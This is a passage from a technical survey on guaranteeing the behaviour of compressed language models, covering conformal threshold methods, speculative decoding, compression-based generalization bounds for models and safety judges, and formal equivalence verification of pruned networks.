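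Lazem and Teahan's remedy is to certify "yes" and "no" answers separately. OpenBioLLM gave only 91 "no" answers in the threshold set, fewer than the 135 needed, so no threshold could be certified and every "no" went to the original. This removed the problem, and the model's estimated cost rose only from 26.4% to 30.6%. MMed-Llama-3.1-70B gave enough "no" answers, 145, but there were too many disagreements among them, so all of its "no" answers also went to the original.

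Separate thresholds also help when the mix of cases changes. If half of OpenBioLLM's answers were "no", its disagreement rate under a single threshold would rise to 9.5%. With separate thresholds, no model exceeded 3.9% at any mix Lazem and Teahan tried, though this assumes the cases within each group stay the same.

The coverage and cost figures above are estimates, because Lazem and Teahan used the same cases to propose thresholds and to test them. For their formal certificate, they used different cases for the two steps and also corrected for the choice between NF4 and LLM.int8(). Under this procedure, costs range from 26.7% to 48.4%, with Llama-3.3-70B at 41.4%. At a stricter target of 1% disagreement, even the less strict analysis with separate thresholds sent every case to the original for five of the 11 models.

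### Agreement is not correctness

CERTA's certificate limits how often the compressed model disagrees with the original, not how often the compressed model is wrong. If the original is wrong on 8% of the accepted cases and the models disagree on at most 5% of them, the compressed model could be wrong on up to 13%. No clinician judged the decisions, so it is also unknown how many disagreements would matter to a patient.

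Lazem and Teahan checked correctness separately by asking the models to find disease names in human-labelled texts. NF4 raised or lowered the F1 score, which combines missed and false findings on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.045 on average. MMed-Llama-3.1-70B improved on both test sets, but OpenBioLLM lost 0.132 on one of them despite its high coverage on the yes-or-no task, so a certificate for one task is little evidence of how well a model will do on another.

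### Conformal risk control

With a threshold set that contains the correct answers, a developer can limit errors directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, gave a general method for limiting the average of any loss that cannot increase as a rule becomes more cautious. For certify-or-escalate, let Lᵢ(τ) be 1 if the compressed model would answer case i wrongly at threshold τ, and 0 if it would answer correctly or escalate. The method chooses the lowest τ for which

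(L₁(τ) + … + Lₙ(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 cases and a 5% target, the compressed model may make at most 49 errors. The extra 1 in the formula counts the next case as an error, the worst outcome, because its loss is not yet known.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means the n cases used to set the threshold and the new case are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new case is then equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is the average loss over all of them. The formula keeps that average at or below α even if the new case is an error. If the new case is not an error, the threshold is at least as strict as necessary, and a stricter threshold can't increase the loss.

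This guarantee covers errors as a share of all requests. If the compressed model answers only 10% of requests, a 5% overall error rate could mean half of its answers are wrong. The error rate among accepted answers is usually more useful, but it can rise as the threshold rises. If 5 of 100 accepted answers are wrong and a higher threshold removes 20 correct ones, the rate goes from 5% to 6.25%. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that their method can fail badly for losses that can rise with the threshold. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) distinguishes their method from those, such as CERTA, that use upper confidence limits to control the error rate among accepted answers.

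Conformal risk control also limits the average error rate across all the threshold sets a developer might have drawn. A procedure that gives a 3% error rate with half of the possible sets and 7% with the other half meets a 5% target. The binomial method instead limits how often a developer ends up with a threshold whose error rate exceeds the target.

*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) applies conformal risk control to pairs of models that choose from a list of options. The cheaper model shortlists every option it scores within λ of its top score. If the shortlist has only one option, the system uses it. Otherwise, the more careful model chooses from the shortlist. The loss is the gap between the careful model's score for the best option overall and its score for the best shortlisted option. Raising λ can only add options to the shortlist, so it can't increase this loss. The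 method needs no access to either model's weights. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) extends risk-control guarantees to longer chains of models by giving each stage a share of the permitted error and certifying the stages one by one.

### Resetting the threshold after quantization

Quantization changes a model's scores as well as its answers, so a threshold set on the original may not suit the compressed model. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a new threshold at each precision for three models on 1,172 school science questions. The models gave no answer when they were too uncertain. The target was an error rate of at most 10% among the answers they gave, with 95% confidence. The researchers repeated the test on 500 random splits of the questions.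 Each cell gives the results at 16, 8 and 4 bits.

| Model | Questions answered | Average error rate | Splits with more than 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 85 / 81 / 76% | 7.0 / 7.0 / 6.9% | 11 / 8 / 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 / 70 / 62% | 6.7 / 6.8 / 6.5% | 9 / 11 / 8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29 / 21 / 6% | 5.4 / 4.5 / 2.5% | 9 / 11 / 15% |

The average error rate stayed below 10% at every precision, but the models answered fewer questions at 4 bits. With the 4-bit Gemma, a system that escalates unanswered questions would pass 94% of all questions to the original model.

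The target was missed in 8 to 15% of the splits, although it should have been missed in at most 5%. A more likely cause than the small threshold sets, which Salem and colleagues blame, is that they tried 100 thresholds without correcting for multiple testing. An exact binomial limit is valid for a set of any size. Splitting a fixed pool of questions in half also exaggerates failures, because when the half used to set the threshold has unusually few errors, the test half has more.

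Salem and colleagues tested what happens when a developer keeps the old threshold after changing the prompt, but not after quantizing the model. When they asked Qwen3-4B to reason before answering, its error rate rose to 20.3% under the old threshold. A new threshold lowered it to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions. Raising the share of hard test questions from a third to a half also caused failures, with the error rate exceeding 10% in 47% of the splits. That figure partly reflects their definition of a hard question as one on which the model itself was uncertain. When they used another model's uncertainty instead, the figure was 31%.

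### When no threshold is good enough

Some targets are out of reach unless the compressed model passes on a large share of cases. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) works out the smallest possible share. Suppose a model would be wrong on a share μ of all cases, and it answers a share p of them with an error rate of at most α. Its errors on the answered cases make up at most αp of all cases. Even if it would be wrong on every case it passes on, those add at most 1 − p. Therefore μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), and rearranging gives

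share passed on = 1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

On the task of finding names in news text, a 4-bit Qwen2.5-72B had an error rate of 24%, so to meet a 10% error target it had to pass at least 15.6% of cases to the original. The 3-billion-parameter version had an error rate of 42% and had to pass on at least 35.6%. A better statistical method or more examples for setting the threshold can't lower these minimums.

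The same formula applies to disagreement with the original model. In Lazem and Teahan's test, the plainly rounded 4-bit Llama-3-8B disagreed with the original on 29.4% of cases, so with a 5% target it had to escalate at least 25.7%. It escalated 85%. A model reaches the minimum only if it disagrees with the original on every case it escalates, and decision margins don't separate cases that well. The binomial test also requires some margin for chance variation.

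Kotte then applied thresholds set on one dataset to another in 16 cases where the model's overall error rate exceeded the target. In 14 of them, the error rate among the questions the model answered also exceeded the target. A method that keeps adjusting the threshold using feedback on the model's answers did no better. A monitor that was given the correct result for every input, including those the model had not answered, certified none of the 16 cases and so gave no false assurance.

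An operator with access to the original model can get some of this feedback by also sending it a random sample of the accepted cases. This would reveal whether the two models have begun to disagree more often, but not the errors they share. Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that weighting the cases used to set the threshold can restore their guarantee when some kinds of request become more common, if the operator knows by how much and the correct answers to each kind stay the same.

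### Letting the original check every token

Certify-or-escalate permits some disagreement so that the original can stay idle in most cases. Speculative decoding, which *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) credits to Leviathan and colleagues (2023), permits none. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks all of them. A compressed copy of the large model can serve as the draft model. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) sets out one round as follows:

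1. The draft model writes K tokens, and the software stores its probabilities q at each position.
2. The original processes all K tokens in a single pass, which gives its own probabilities p at each position and at the next one.
3. Going from left to right, the software accepts each drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p − q).
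5. If it accepts all K tokens, it draws one more from the original's probabilities.

Suppose the draft model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the original gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The software accepts the first token 5/7 of the times it is proposed, so the probability that it is proposed and accepted is 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.5. The software always accepts the other two, so their probabilities at this stage are 0.2 and 0.1. The remaining 0.2 is the probability of a rejection, after which the software chooses a replacement. The original gives the second and third tokens 0.1 more each than the draft model does, so the software chooses each of them half of the time, which adds 0.1 to each probability. The final probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the same as the original's.

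The general proof follows the same steps. A token appears through acceptance with probability q · min(1, p/q) = min(p, q). The probability of a rejection is 1 − Σ min(p, q), which equals Σ max(0, p − q), the number that the replacement probabilities are divided by. The two cancel, so replacement adds exactly max(0, p − q), and

min(p, q) + max(0, p − q) = p

The quality of the draft model therefore affects only speed. If a compressed draft model no longer refuses dangerous requests, the whole system still refuses them as often as the original would.

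The result is exact only up to rounding. *SpecPilot* (2026) explains that checking several tokens together can change the order of additions, which matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. Where its standard system first diverged from ordinary generation, one of the two competing tokens was at most about 1.26 times as likely as the other. Checking at low precision can also change tokens that are not nearly tied. *Quasar* (2026) proposes quantizing the checking pass to save time, so the output follows the quantized model instead of the original. Other variants lose the guarantee by accepting more drafted tokens than the exact rule allows. According to *SpecPilot*, such losses are hard to detect because word-for-word comparison of outputs rejects sound systems and measuring task accuracy misses faulty ones.

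The speed gain depends on how often the software accepts the draft. With the probabilities above, it accepts 80% of drafted tokens. If that rate held independently at every position, a draft of four tokens would yield on average

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4

tokens per pass of the original. If each drafting step takes a quarter as long as that pass, and checking several tokens takes no longer than generating one, the round takes as long as two ordinary steps, so text appears about 1.7 times as fast. At an acceptance rate of 30%, the round would yield only 1.4 tokens, and the system would be slower than the original alone.

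Speculative decoding doesn't reduce the memory or total computation a model needs. The original still processes every output token, plus drafted tokens that the software discards. *Quasar* notes that checking the draft normally requires loading the original's full-precision weights. Based on Lazem and Teahan's measurements, holding Qwen2.5-72B and its NF4 copy together would take about 189 GB, compared with 146 GB for the original alone.

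## What can be guaranteed on text the model has never seen?

Passing uncertain cases to the original model works only where that model is available. A developer who releases the compressed model alone needs a limit on how often it will be wrong on new text. Compression can help provide this limit, because a model that takes few bits to describe has little room to memorize its training data. If it still fits that data well, it has probably learned patterns that also hold in new text. This is called the Occam argument, after the principle that simpler explanations are preferable.

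### Why a short description limits the error

A model that guesses the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, about one in a million, of getting them all right. Ten bits can describe 1,024 models, and if all of them were guessing, the chance that any got a perfect score would be at most about 1 in 1,000. A perfect score from a 10-bit model is therefore strong evidence that it isn't guessing. Thirty bits can describe about a billion models, and if all of them were guessing, about 1,000 would get a perfect score, so a perfect score from a 30-bit model would be almost no evidence of that.

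To make this general, let R be a model's true error rate and R̂ its error rate on m independent examples. For a single model chosen before anyone saw the examples, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability that R exceeds R̂ by more than ε at no more than exp(−2mε²). At most 2ᴮ models have a description of B bits, so the probability that this happens to any of them is at most 2ᴮ · exp(−2mε²). Setting this equal to δ, the accepted risk of a wrong certificate, and solving for ε gives

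R ≤ R̂ + √( (B · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) )

This bound holds for all the models at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so a developer may train on the same examples and pick any of the models afterwards. The descriptions can also differ in length. A model described in B bits then gets a share δ · 2⁻ᴮ of the accepted risk, and the shares add up to at most δ as long as no description is the beginning of another. PAC-Bayes (PAC for "probably approximately correct") bounds extend the argument to a random choice among models, replacing B · ln 2 with a measure of how far the probabilities of that choice depart from the shares set in advance.

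With a 1,000-bit description, 100,000 examples and 95% confidence, the square root adds 5.9 points to the training error. A sharper version of the inequality gives a much lower limit on the true error when the training error is small. At zero training error, the limit falls from 5.9% to 0.7%.

### The problem of scale

Language models are far too large for this formula to be useful when applied directly. A model with seven billion weights at 4 bits each takes up 28 billion bits, which multiplied by ln 2 is about 19 billion nats, the natural-logarithm equivalent of bits. With a million examples, the formula adds about 9,850 percentage points to the error rate. Such a limit is vacuous, meaning correct but too loose to be informative. Adding only 10 points would take about 970 billion independent examples or, with the same million examples, a model that can be described in less than 4 kilobytes.

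The first non-vacuous bounds for language models came from Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They had to accept three restrictions:

1. They trained the models from scratch in a special form called SubLoRA. A random seed reproduces the starting weights, and training adjusts only a small set of numbers that expand into changes to those weights. The description therefore needs only the seed, these numbers and a few settings.
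2. They mixed each prediction with a small uniform probability for every token. Without this, a single token to which the model gave almost no probability could make the loss arbitrarily large, and the formula needs a loss with a ceiling.
3. They counted whole documents as examples, because the tokens within a document are not independent.

For a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, the guaranteed upper limit on the next-token error rate was 96.4%, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. The limit on the loss was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing. The restrictions made the model much worse. Its loss on new text was 10.53 bits per token, a perplexity of roughly 1,500, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. The same architecture trained normally reached 4.35 bits, a perplexity of about 20, but its limit was 70.76 bits, which is vacuous because it is worse than guessing.

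Seven months later, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, removed the first and third restrictions. They used an inequality for dependent sequences, which compares each token's loss with its expected value given the preceding text. This let them count the 1.2 trillion tokens of a public dataset as examples, instead of its documents. Having so many examples allowed them to describe every weight of an ordinary model quantized to 2 bits after training.

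| Model at 2 bits | Limit on next-token error | Limit on loss (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 47.5% | 4.28 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 47.9% | 4.51 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 58.3% | 6.39 |
| Random guessing | 99.99% | 14.97 |

The largest model has the weakest guarantee, although it predicts text best. In the formula above, storing each weight in 2 bits adds about 6 points to the error limit for a model with 7 billion weights and about 20 points for one with 70 billion.

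With the move to tokens, the bound also no longer covers new contexts. It limits the average error when the contexts in the sample stay fixed and only the next token after each is drawn afresh. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many contexts allow several continuations, especially at the start of a sentence, so a model can't do well just by memorizing the one it saw. They also estimated this average error for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. That is weak evidence, because almost any measure of quality improves with size within one model family.

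Another of their experiments supports the Occam argument more directly. As they quantized small GPT-2 models more coarsely, the models forgot random number sequences, which they could only have memorized, far faster than sequences that followed short rules.

### Charging for behaviour instead of weights

The formula charges for every bit of the weights, even bits that make no difference to the model's answers. Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, charge for the behaviour instead. Their smallest example has three possible models, each with three weights and an equal share of the accepted risk:

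- Model 1: (−1, −1, +1)
- Model 2: (−1, +1, +1)
- Model 3: (+1, −1, +1)

Suppose three models are equally likely, and models 1 and 2 have the same loss on every input. Specifying model 1 takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. Specifying only the behaviour it shares with model 2, which has a combined probability of 2/3, takes log₂ (3/2) ≈ 0.585 bits, exactly one bit fewer.

The argument remains valid because two models that are right and wrong on the same inputs have only one chance of a lucky score between them. If N of the 2ᴮ possible models behave identically, the complexity penalty falls from B to B − log₂ N bits. Quantization makes such duplicates more common because rounding the activations can erase the effect of small differences between weights. The penalty therefore also depends on how the activations are rounded, which a count of weight bits doesn't capture.

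Finding all the duplicates in a real model is impractical, but any group of proven duplicates gives a valid reduction. Eamaz and Soltanalian tested this on six versions of a character-level model trained on Shakespeare, with 11,072 parameters and a context of 32 characters. They looked for changes to the stored token embeddings, the numbers that represent each character, that disappear when the model rounds its input. The duplicates found this way shortened the models' compressed descriptions, which were about 87,600 bits long, by about 2,600 to 7,000 bits.

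In one version, the measured loss was 3.30 bits per character. Describing all the weights gave a limit of 5.11, lossless compression lowered it to 5.09, and counting the bits needed to describe the model's behaviour instead of its weights lowered it to 5.07. Guessing uniformly among the 65 characters would give 6.02. Across the six versions, counting behaviour gave limits 0.51 to 1.30% lower than lossless compression did. The gains are small partly because the amount added to the measured loss grows with the square root of the description length, so saving 8% of the bits shrinks that amount by only about 4%.

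The guarantee also covers only random draws from the 1,115,362 positions in one fixed Shakespeare file, which includes the model's training text, so it does not extend to unseen text. Running the model on every position would give the exact answer, so the experiment demonstrates the method, but its guarantee is not needed. For larger models, the savings were negligible compared with the full description. In one test on GPT-2, duplicates saved about 14 to 15 bits of the millions needed to describe two weight matrices, and the limit for those matrices stayed at 100%.

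### Limiting the damage relative to the original

A more useful result, from Eamaz and Soltanalian, limits the average damage from compression. They define damage on each text as the amount by which the compressed model's loss exceeds the original's, or zero if the compressed model does better, so improvements on some texts can't offset damage on others. Adding the limit on average damage to the original model's average loss gives a limit on the compressed model's average loss.

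If the original model and the compression recipe don't depend on the test sample, the description has to cover only the choice among compressed versions, which avoids the problem of scale. In a test on GPT-2, the choice was which three of the 12 feed-forward blocks to compress and whether to give their weights two or three possible values. There are 440 options, so describing the chosen one takes less than 9 bits. With 4,096 texts drawn from a fixed collection of Wikipedia articles, the limit on damage for the best version was 0.50 nats per token. The damage measured on a separate sample was 0.36.

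The same paper uses decision margins to identify output-layer weights that can be edited without changing any prediction. It adds up the largest reduction each permitted edit could make in the preferred token's lead over a rival. If the total is smaller than the lead, no combination of these edits can put the rival ahead, so there is no need to test each combination.

In a GPT-2 model with a 1-bit output layer, 50,623 weights could change sign in any combination without affecting any of 23,735 predictions. This is certain for those contexts, but the 1-bit layer already got 82.8% of its predictions wrong. Eamaz and Soltanalian also applied the method to two more capable models and checked the edits on 8,192 fresh Wikipedia passages. A passage counted as a failure if any permitted combination of sign changes altered any of eight predictions.

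| Model | Editable weights | Failures | Upper limit on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 27,550 | 4 | 0.217% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 21,874 | 0 | 0.121% |

Both results are for models that store their record of earlier tokens at 8 bits, and both compare the edited model with the same model with unedited weights. The limits come from counting failures on fresh text, as in an ordinary test, rather than from the length of a description. The edits would also save very little memory. In a longer test on SmolLM2, the method certified changes to 32,768 weights, only 0.033% of the non-zero weights in the output layer. The result is more useful for showing which stored weights could be faulty without affecting the output.

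### Guarantees for safety judges

A developer can also shorten the description by counting only what changed during fine-tuning. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, do this for judges, models that decide whether a prompt or another model's reply is safe. They freeze existing judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and train a small adaptor. The frozen model adds nothing to the description's length as long as it doesn't depend on the examples used to compute the bound.

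Ordinary LoRA adaptors are still too large, and their bounds were vacuous in every test. Lamb and colleagues therefore use an extreme form, LoRA-GT, which can train as few as one number per layer. On a 32-layer judge, the trained numbers take 64 bits at 2 bits each, and their shared scale takes another 16. A separate scale for each layer would have raised the total from 80 bits to 576.

The table gives their results for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard.

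| Benchmark | Labelled examples | Test error, ordinary LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Guaranteed limit, LoRA-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 9.7% | 15.8% | 36.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 10.7% | 14.3% | 26.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 11.2% | 15.1% | 17.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.1% | 16.2% | 16.9% |

With 300,000 examples, the limit is less than a point above the measured error. But judges trained with LoRA-GT made 2 to 6 points more errors than those trained with ordinary LoRA. How far to compress the adaptor depends on the amount of data. On average, 2 bits gave the tightest limits on the two small benchmarks and 4 bits on the two large ones, where the errors that rounding adds matter more than a shorter description.

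The same reasoning applies to a judge that is a compressed model. If a developer first quantized the whole judge without using the labelled examples, only the adaptor would add to the bound's complexity penalty. The bound would cover the quantized judge as it runs, including any errors from rounding.

### Why not simply use a held-out test?

A held-out test gives a simpler guarantee and is the better method for most compressed models. If the developer finishes the model before looking at the test examples, there is only one model to consider, so B is zero. With 3,000 test examples and 95% confidence, the formula then adds 2.2 points to the measured error, whether the model has 11,000 parameters or 70 billion. If the developer uses the same test to choose the best of 1,000 compressed versions, the formula still adds only 4.1 points.

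The compression bound has an advantage when labelled data are too scarce to spare any for testing. Lamb and colleagues compared it with a held-out test, holding out between 0.1% and 50% of the training data. The compression bound was tighter by up to 27 points on Egida, but 0.1% of that dataset is about one example. The held-out test became tighter at around 10% on Egida (roughly 80 examples) and OpenAI Moderation (roughly 130), and at around 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two stayed within 3 points of each other.

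Compression bounds also help explain why a model generalizes, which a held-out score can't do. Lamb and colleagues found that shorter adaptors had tighter bounds almost regardless of the judge's size. But the bounds did not help them choose more accurate judges. For one judge, picking the adaptor with the tightest bound gave an average test error of 21.7%, compared with 20.9% for picking the one with the lowest held-out error.

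A certificate for behaviour remains valid after any edit that leaves the behaviour unchanged, which Eamaz and Soltanalian argue is a further benefit. But a held-out result also remains valid after such an edit, and both rely on a proof that the edit does not change the behaviour.

### What an average leaves out

Both kinds of bound assume that future inputs come from the same source as the examples, much as conformal thresholds do. For a judge, Lamb and colleagues note that the source includes the model whose replies the judge checks, that model's settings and system prompt, and the mix of user requests. If any of these changes, the developer must recalculate the limit with new labelled examples.

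Even without such a change, a low average error rate can hide a serious failure. A judge with an error rate below 16.9% could miss every case of a hazard that makes up 5% of the replies. The error rate also gives false alarms and missed dangers equal weight. If 5% of replies are unsafe, a judge that calls everything safe has an error rate of 5%, well below every limit in the table. A separate limit on the error rate for unsafe replies would expose such a judge, but it requires enough labelled unsafe replies.

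The bounds on next-token loss are less directly related to what users care about. A model can predict text well and still repeat falsehoods or comply with dangerous requests, and Lotfi and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their bounds may not capture problems such as bias. The bounds also cover only predictions that follow text from the dataset. In use, the model continues its own text, so an early mistake can lead it into contexts that the dataset rarely contains. The bounds limit average loss, so ruling out failure on every possible input would require a separate worst-case proof.

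## Can it be proved that the compressed model never differs?

A proof of equivalence has to cover every input, however rare. The proof is trivial for lossless coding, because the software restores every weight exactly before using it. It is very hard for rounded or pruned models, and researchers have managed it only for networks far smaller than language models.

### Lossless coding

Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, introduced DFloat11, a lossless format for models stored in bfloat16. A bfloat16 number has one sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits, and its value is

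± (1 + f) × 2ᵉ

where e comes from the exponent bits and f, which lies between 0 and 1, from the fraction bits. For example, 0.07 is 1.12 × 2⁻⁴ and 0.82 is 1.64 × 2⁻¹. The exponent sets the rough size of a number, and most weights in a trained model are of similar size. In models such as Llama 3 8B, *ZipServ* (2026) found that three of the 256 possible exponents account for more than 67% of the weights.

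DFloat11 gives common exponents short codes and rare ones long codes. If half the weights had one exponent, a quarter had another and an eighth each had two more, codes of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits would take 1.75 bits on average. The lowest possible average is the entropy,

H = −Σₖ pₖ · log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of weights with exponent k. For real models this is about 2.6 bits, compared with the 8 that bfloat16 uses. The signs and fractions are close to random, so coding them saves almost nothing. The total is therefore about 1 + 7 + 2.6 = 10.6 bits per weight, or 66% of the original size.

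DFloat11 comes close to that limit. Zhang and colleagues used it to compress 15 models to between 68% and 72% of their original size. Llama 3.1 405B went from 812 GB to 551 GB, which fits on one server with eight 80 GB chips. The researchers compared the restored weights with the originals and found them identical bit for bit.

*LCT* (2026) calculates that, for weights that follow a bell curve, coding the whole number instead of the exponent alone would save only another 0.08 bits. To approach 4 bits, a lossless method would have to find patterns that link different weights. *To Compress or Not?* (2025) applies lossless compression to weights already stored in an 8-bit floating-point format, but this preserves only the 8-bit model, including any errors from rounding to 8 bits.

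Lossless coding also slows generation, because the chip has to unpack each block of weights before using it. DFloat11 is slower than an uncompressed model that fits on the chip, but it generated text 1.9 to 38.8 times as fast as one that had to keep some of its weights in ordinary computer memory. The delay matters less when the chip processes many requests together. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026) reports up to 1.6 times the throughput from a newer method that builds the unpacking into the matrix multiplication and allows larger batches. Larger batches can still change the choice between nearly tied tokens, as they can in the original model.

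### Why equivalence is hard to decide

For lossy compression, researchers have mainly studied two properties. Let f be the original network, f′ the compressed one and X a set of inputs.

- **ε-equivalence:** for every input in X, the outputs of f and f′ differ by less than ε.
- **Top-1 equivalence:** for every input in X, f and f′ give the highest score to the same option.

A compressed model can give the same top answer as the original with different scores, for example if every score is doubled. It can also give a different top answer with nearly the same scores, because a tiny change can reverse a near-tie.

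Most of the theory concerns networks whose only nonlinear step is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each ReLU is either on or off, and once we fix which ones are on, the network is a linear formula that is easy to check. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, about 10⁹⁰.

No method is likely to avoid this explosion in every case. ReLUs can compute logical operations. For example, if x and y are each 0 or 1, ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 only when both are 1. We can therefore turn a logic puzzle into a network that outputs 1 for a solution and 0 otherwise, with some extra neurons to handle fractional inputs. If we add this network's output to a copy of the original model, the two models are equivalent exactly when the puzzle has no solution. With a fast equivalence test, we could quickly determine whether each such puzzle has a solution, which most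 computer scientists believe is impossible.

Earlier work had shown that deciding ε-equivalence is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, and *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proved the same for top-1 equivalence. This means that an input on which the networks differ is easy to check, but nobody knows a similarly short proof that works whenever no such input exists. These results concern the hardest cases, so a proof may still be easy for a particular pair of networks.

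### Tracking the difference

Consider a network that computes ReLU(x) and a slightly altered version that computes ReLU(1.03x), for inputs from −1 to 1. A tool that analyzes each network separately finds that the first output lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 1.03. These ranges alone cannot rule out that, for the same input, the first network outputs 0 and the second outputs 1.03, a difference of 1.03.

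This is far too pessimistic because both networks receive the same x. Before the ReLU, the difference between them is 1.03x − x = 0.03x, which is at most 0.03 in size. Replacing negative numbers with zero can't move two numbers further apart, so the difference after the ReLU is also at most 0.03. Differential verification follows the difference through the network in this way.

In a network with many layers, the difference δ before the ReLUs of layer k is

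δₖ = (Wₖ − W′ₖ) · xₖ₋₁ + W′ₖ · δₖ₋₁

where W and W′ are the original and compressed weights, xₖ₋₁ is the original's activations from the previous layer and δₖ₋₁ is the difference between the two networks' activations there. The first term is the new error from changing this layer's weights, and the second is the old error passed on. If compression changed the weights only slightly, the first term is small.

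Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, built the first tool of this kind for pairs of networks with the same structure. As a basic check, they tested whether several tools could prove that a network is equivalent to an exact copy of itself. ReluDiff did so in under a second. ReluVal, which analyses one network at a time, ran out of time after several hours, and DeepPoly, another such tool, could not have succeeded however long it ran. ReluDiff also proved 745 of 842 properties of networks for aircraft collision avoidance, digit recognition and activity recognition, while no other tool proved more than 413.

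When the bound is too loose, ReluDiff splits the set of inputs and recomputes the bound on each part. In the example, both outputs are zero for x below 0, and the difference is exactly 0.03x for x above 0. Splitting works well with few input variables, but halving the range of each of the 784 pixels in a digit image even once would give 2⁷⁸⁴ parts.

*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reduced the need for splitting. ReluDiff often replaces the difference after a ReLU with a fixed range, which discards its connection to the input. NeuroDiff bounds it with sloping planes that keep some of that connection, and gives certain differences their own symbols so that errors can cancel in later layers. The paper compares the methods on a small network with two inputs, each between −2 and 2, whose weights have been rounded to whole numbers:

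| Method | Bounds on the output difference |
|---|---|
| Each network separately | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| NeuroDiff, sloping planes only | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| NeuroDiff, planes and extra symbols | −1.65 to 1.18 |

In larger tests, NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times as fast as ReluDiff.

### Requiring agreement only on confident answers

VeryDiff, a tool by Teuber and colleagues, represents each neuron's value as a sum of shared unknowns between −1 and 1, so that terms common to both networks cancel. On one set of digit-recognition problems, it proved ε-equivalence in 352 cases, compared with 175 for the best competing tool.

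Tracking the difference did not help with top-1 equivalence, and even slowed the proofs down. Suppose the tool has shown that compression changes the lead of one option over another by at most 0.06. If we know only that the original's preferred option is ahead, its lead could be close to zero, and the compressed network's lead could then be as low as −0.06. The original's lead is close to zero wherever it switches from one answer to another. Teuber and colleagues conclude that proving top-1 equivalence over large regions is typically impossible, because pruning always changes some of the network's behaviour.

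They therefore require the same answer only where the original's confidence is at least some level c. If the top option has probability c or more, every other option has at most 1 − c. Since softmax turns differences between scores into ratios of probabilities, the top option's lead is at least

ln( c / (1 − c) )

At 90% confidence this is ln 9, or about 2.2. A change of 0.06 can't reverse such a lead.

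Teuber and colleagues tested this on pruned and retrained networks that classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. VeryDiff certified 77 cases, while α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier, certified 18. On the cases both could solve, VeryDiff's median speed-up was more than 300-fold. However, some certificates covered very little. For three networks, both tools could prove agreement only where the original network's confidence was at least 99.99999%.

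This certificate depends on the original network's confidence, which an operator running only the compressed network can't see. But if the proof limits how much the lead can change on every input in the region, the same argument works with the compressed network's lead. Certify-or-escalate would then have a logical guarantee instead of a statistical one.

### Requiring agreement on most inputs

*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) relaxes the requirement differently. The outputs need to be within ε of each other only on a stated share of inputs. The method bounds the difference with linear formulas, then uses the variance of those formulas to calculate an upper limit on how often the difference can exceed ε.

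For a pruned image classifier, requiring the guarantee to hold for 99.99% of inputs instead of all of them allowed pixel values to vary over a range 9 to 20% wider. The 99.99% is a share of random pixel values near a given image, not of the images people would actually send. An attacker could also search for inputs in the remaining 0.01%.

The probability bounds can be very loose. In one illustration, an input x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the difference between the networks lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. SimCert's formula guarantees a difference of at most 0.5 for at least 23.6% of inputs, compared with 13.9% for an older formula. The true share is at least 77.8%, because the upper limit never exceeds 0.43 and the lower limit falls below −0.5 only when x is below about −0.56.

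### How large can the networks be?

The particle-physics networks have 16 inputs and two or four hidden layers of 20 to 80 neurons. VeryDiff's largest test network, a digit classifier with three layers of 1,024 neurons, has about 2.9 million weights. Li and colleagues' image classifier has five layers of 2,048 neurons, or roughly 23 million weights. A language model with 7 billion weights is about 300 times the size of that classifier. The proofs for the image networks also cover only small changes to particular images, such as changes to 30 pixels while the rest stay fixed.

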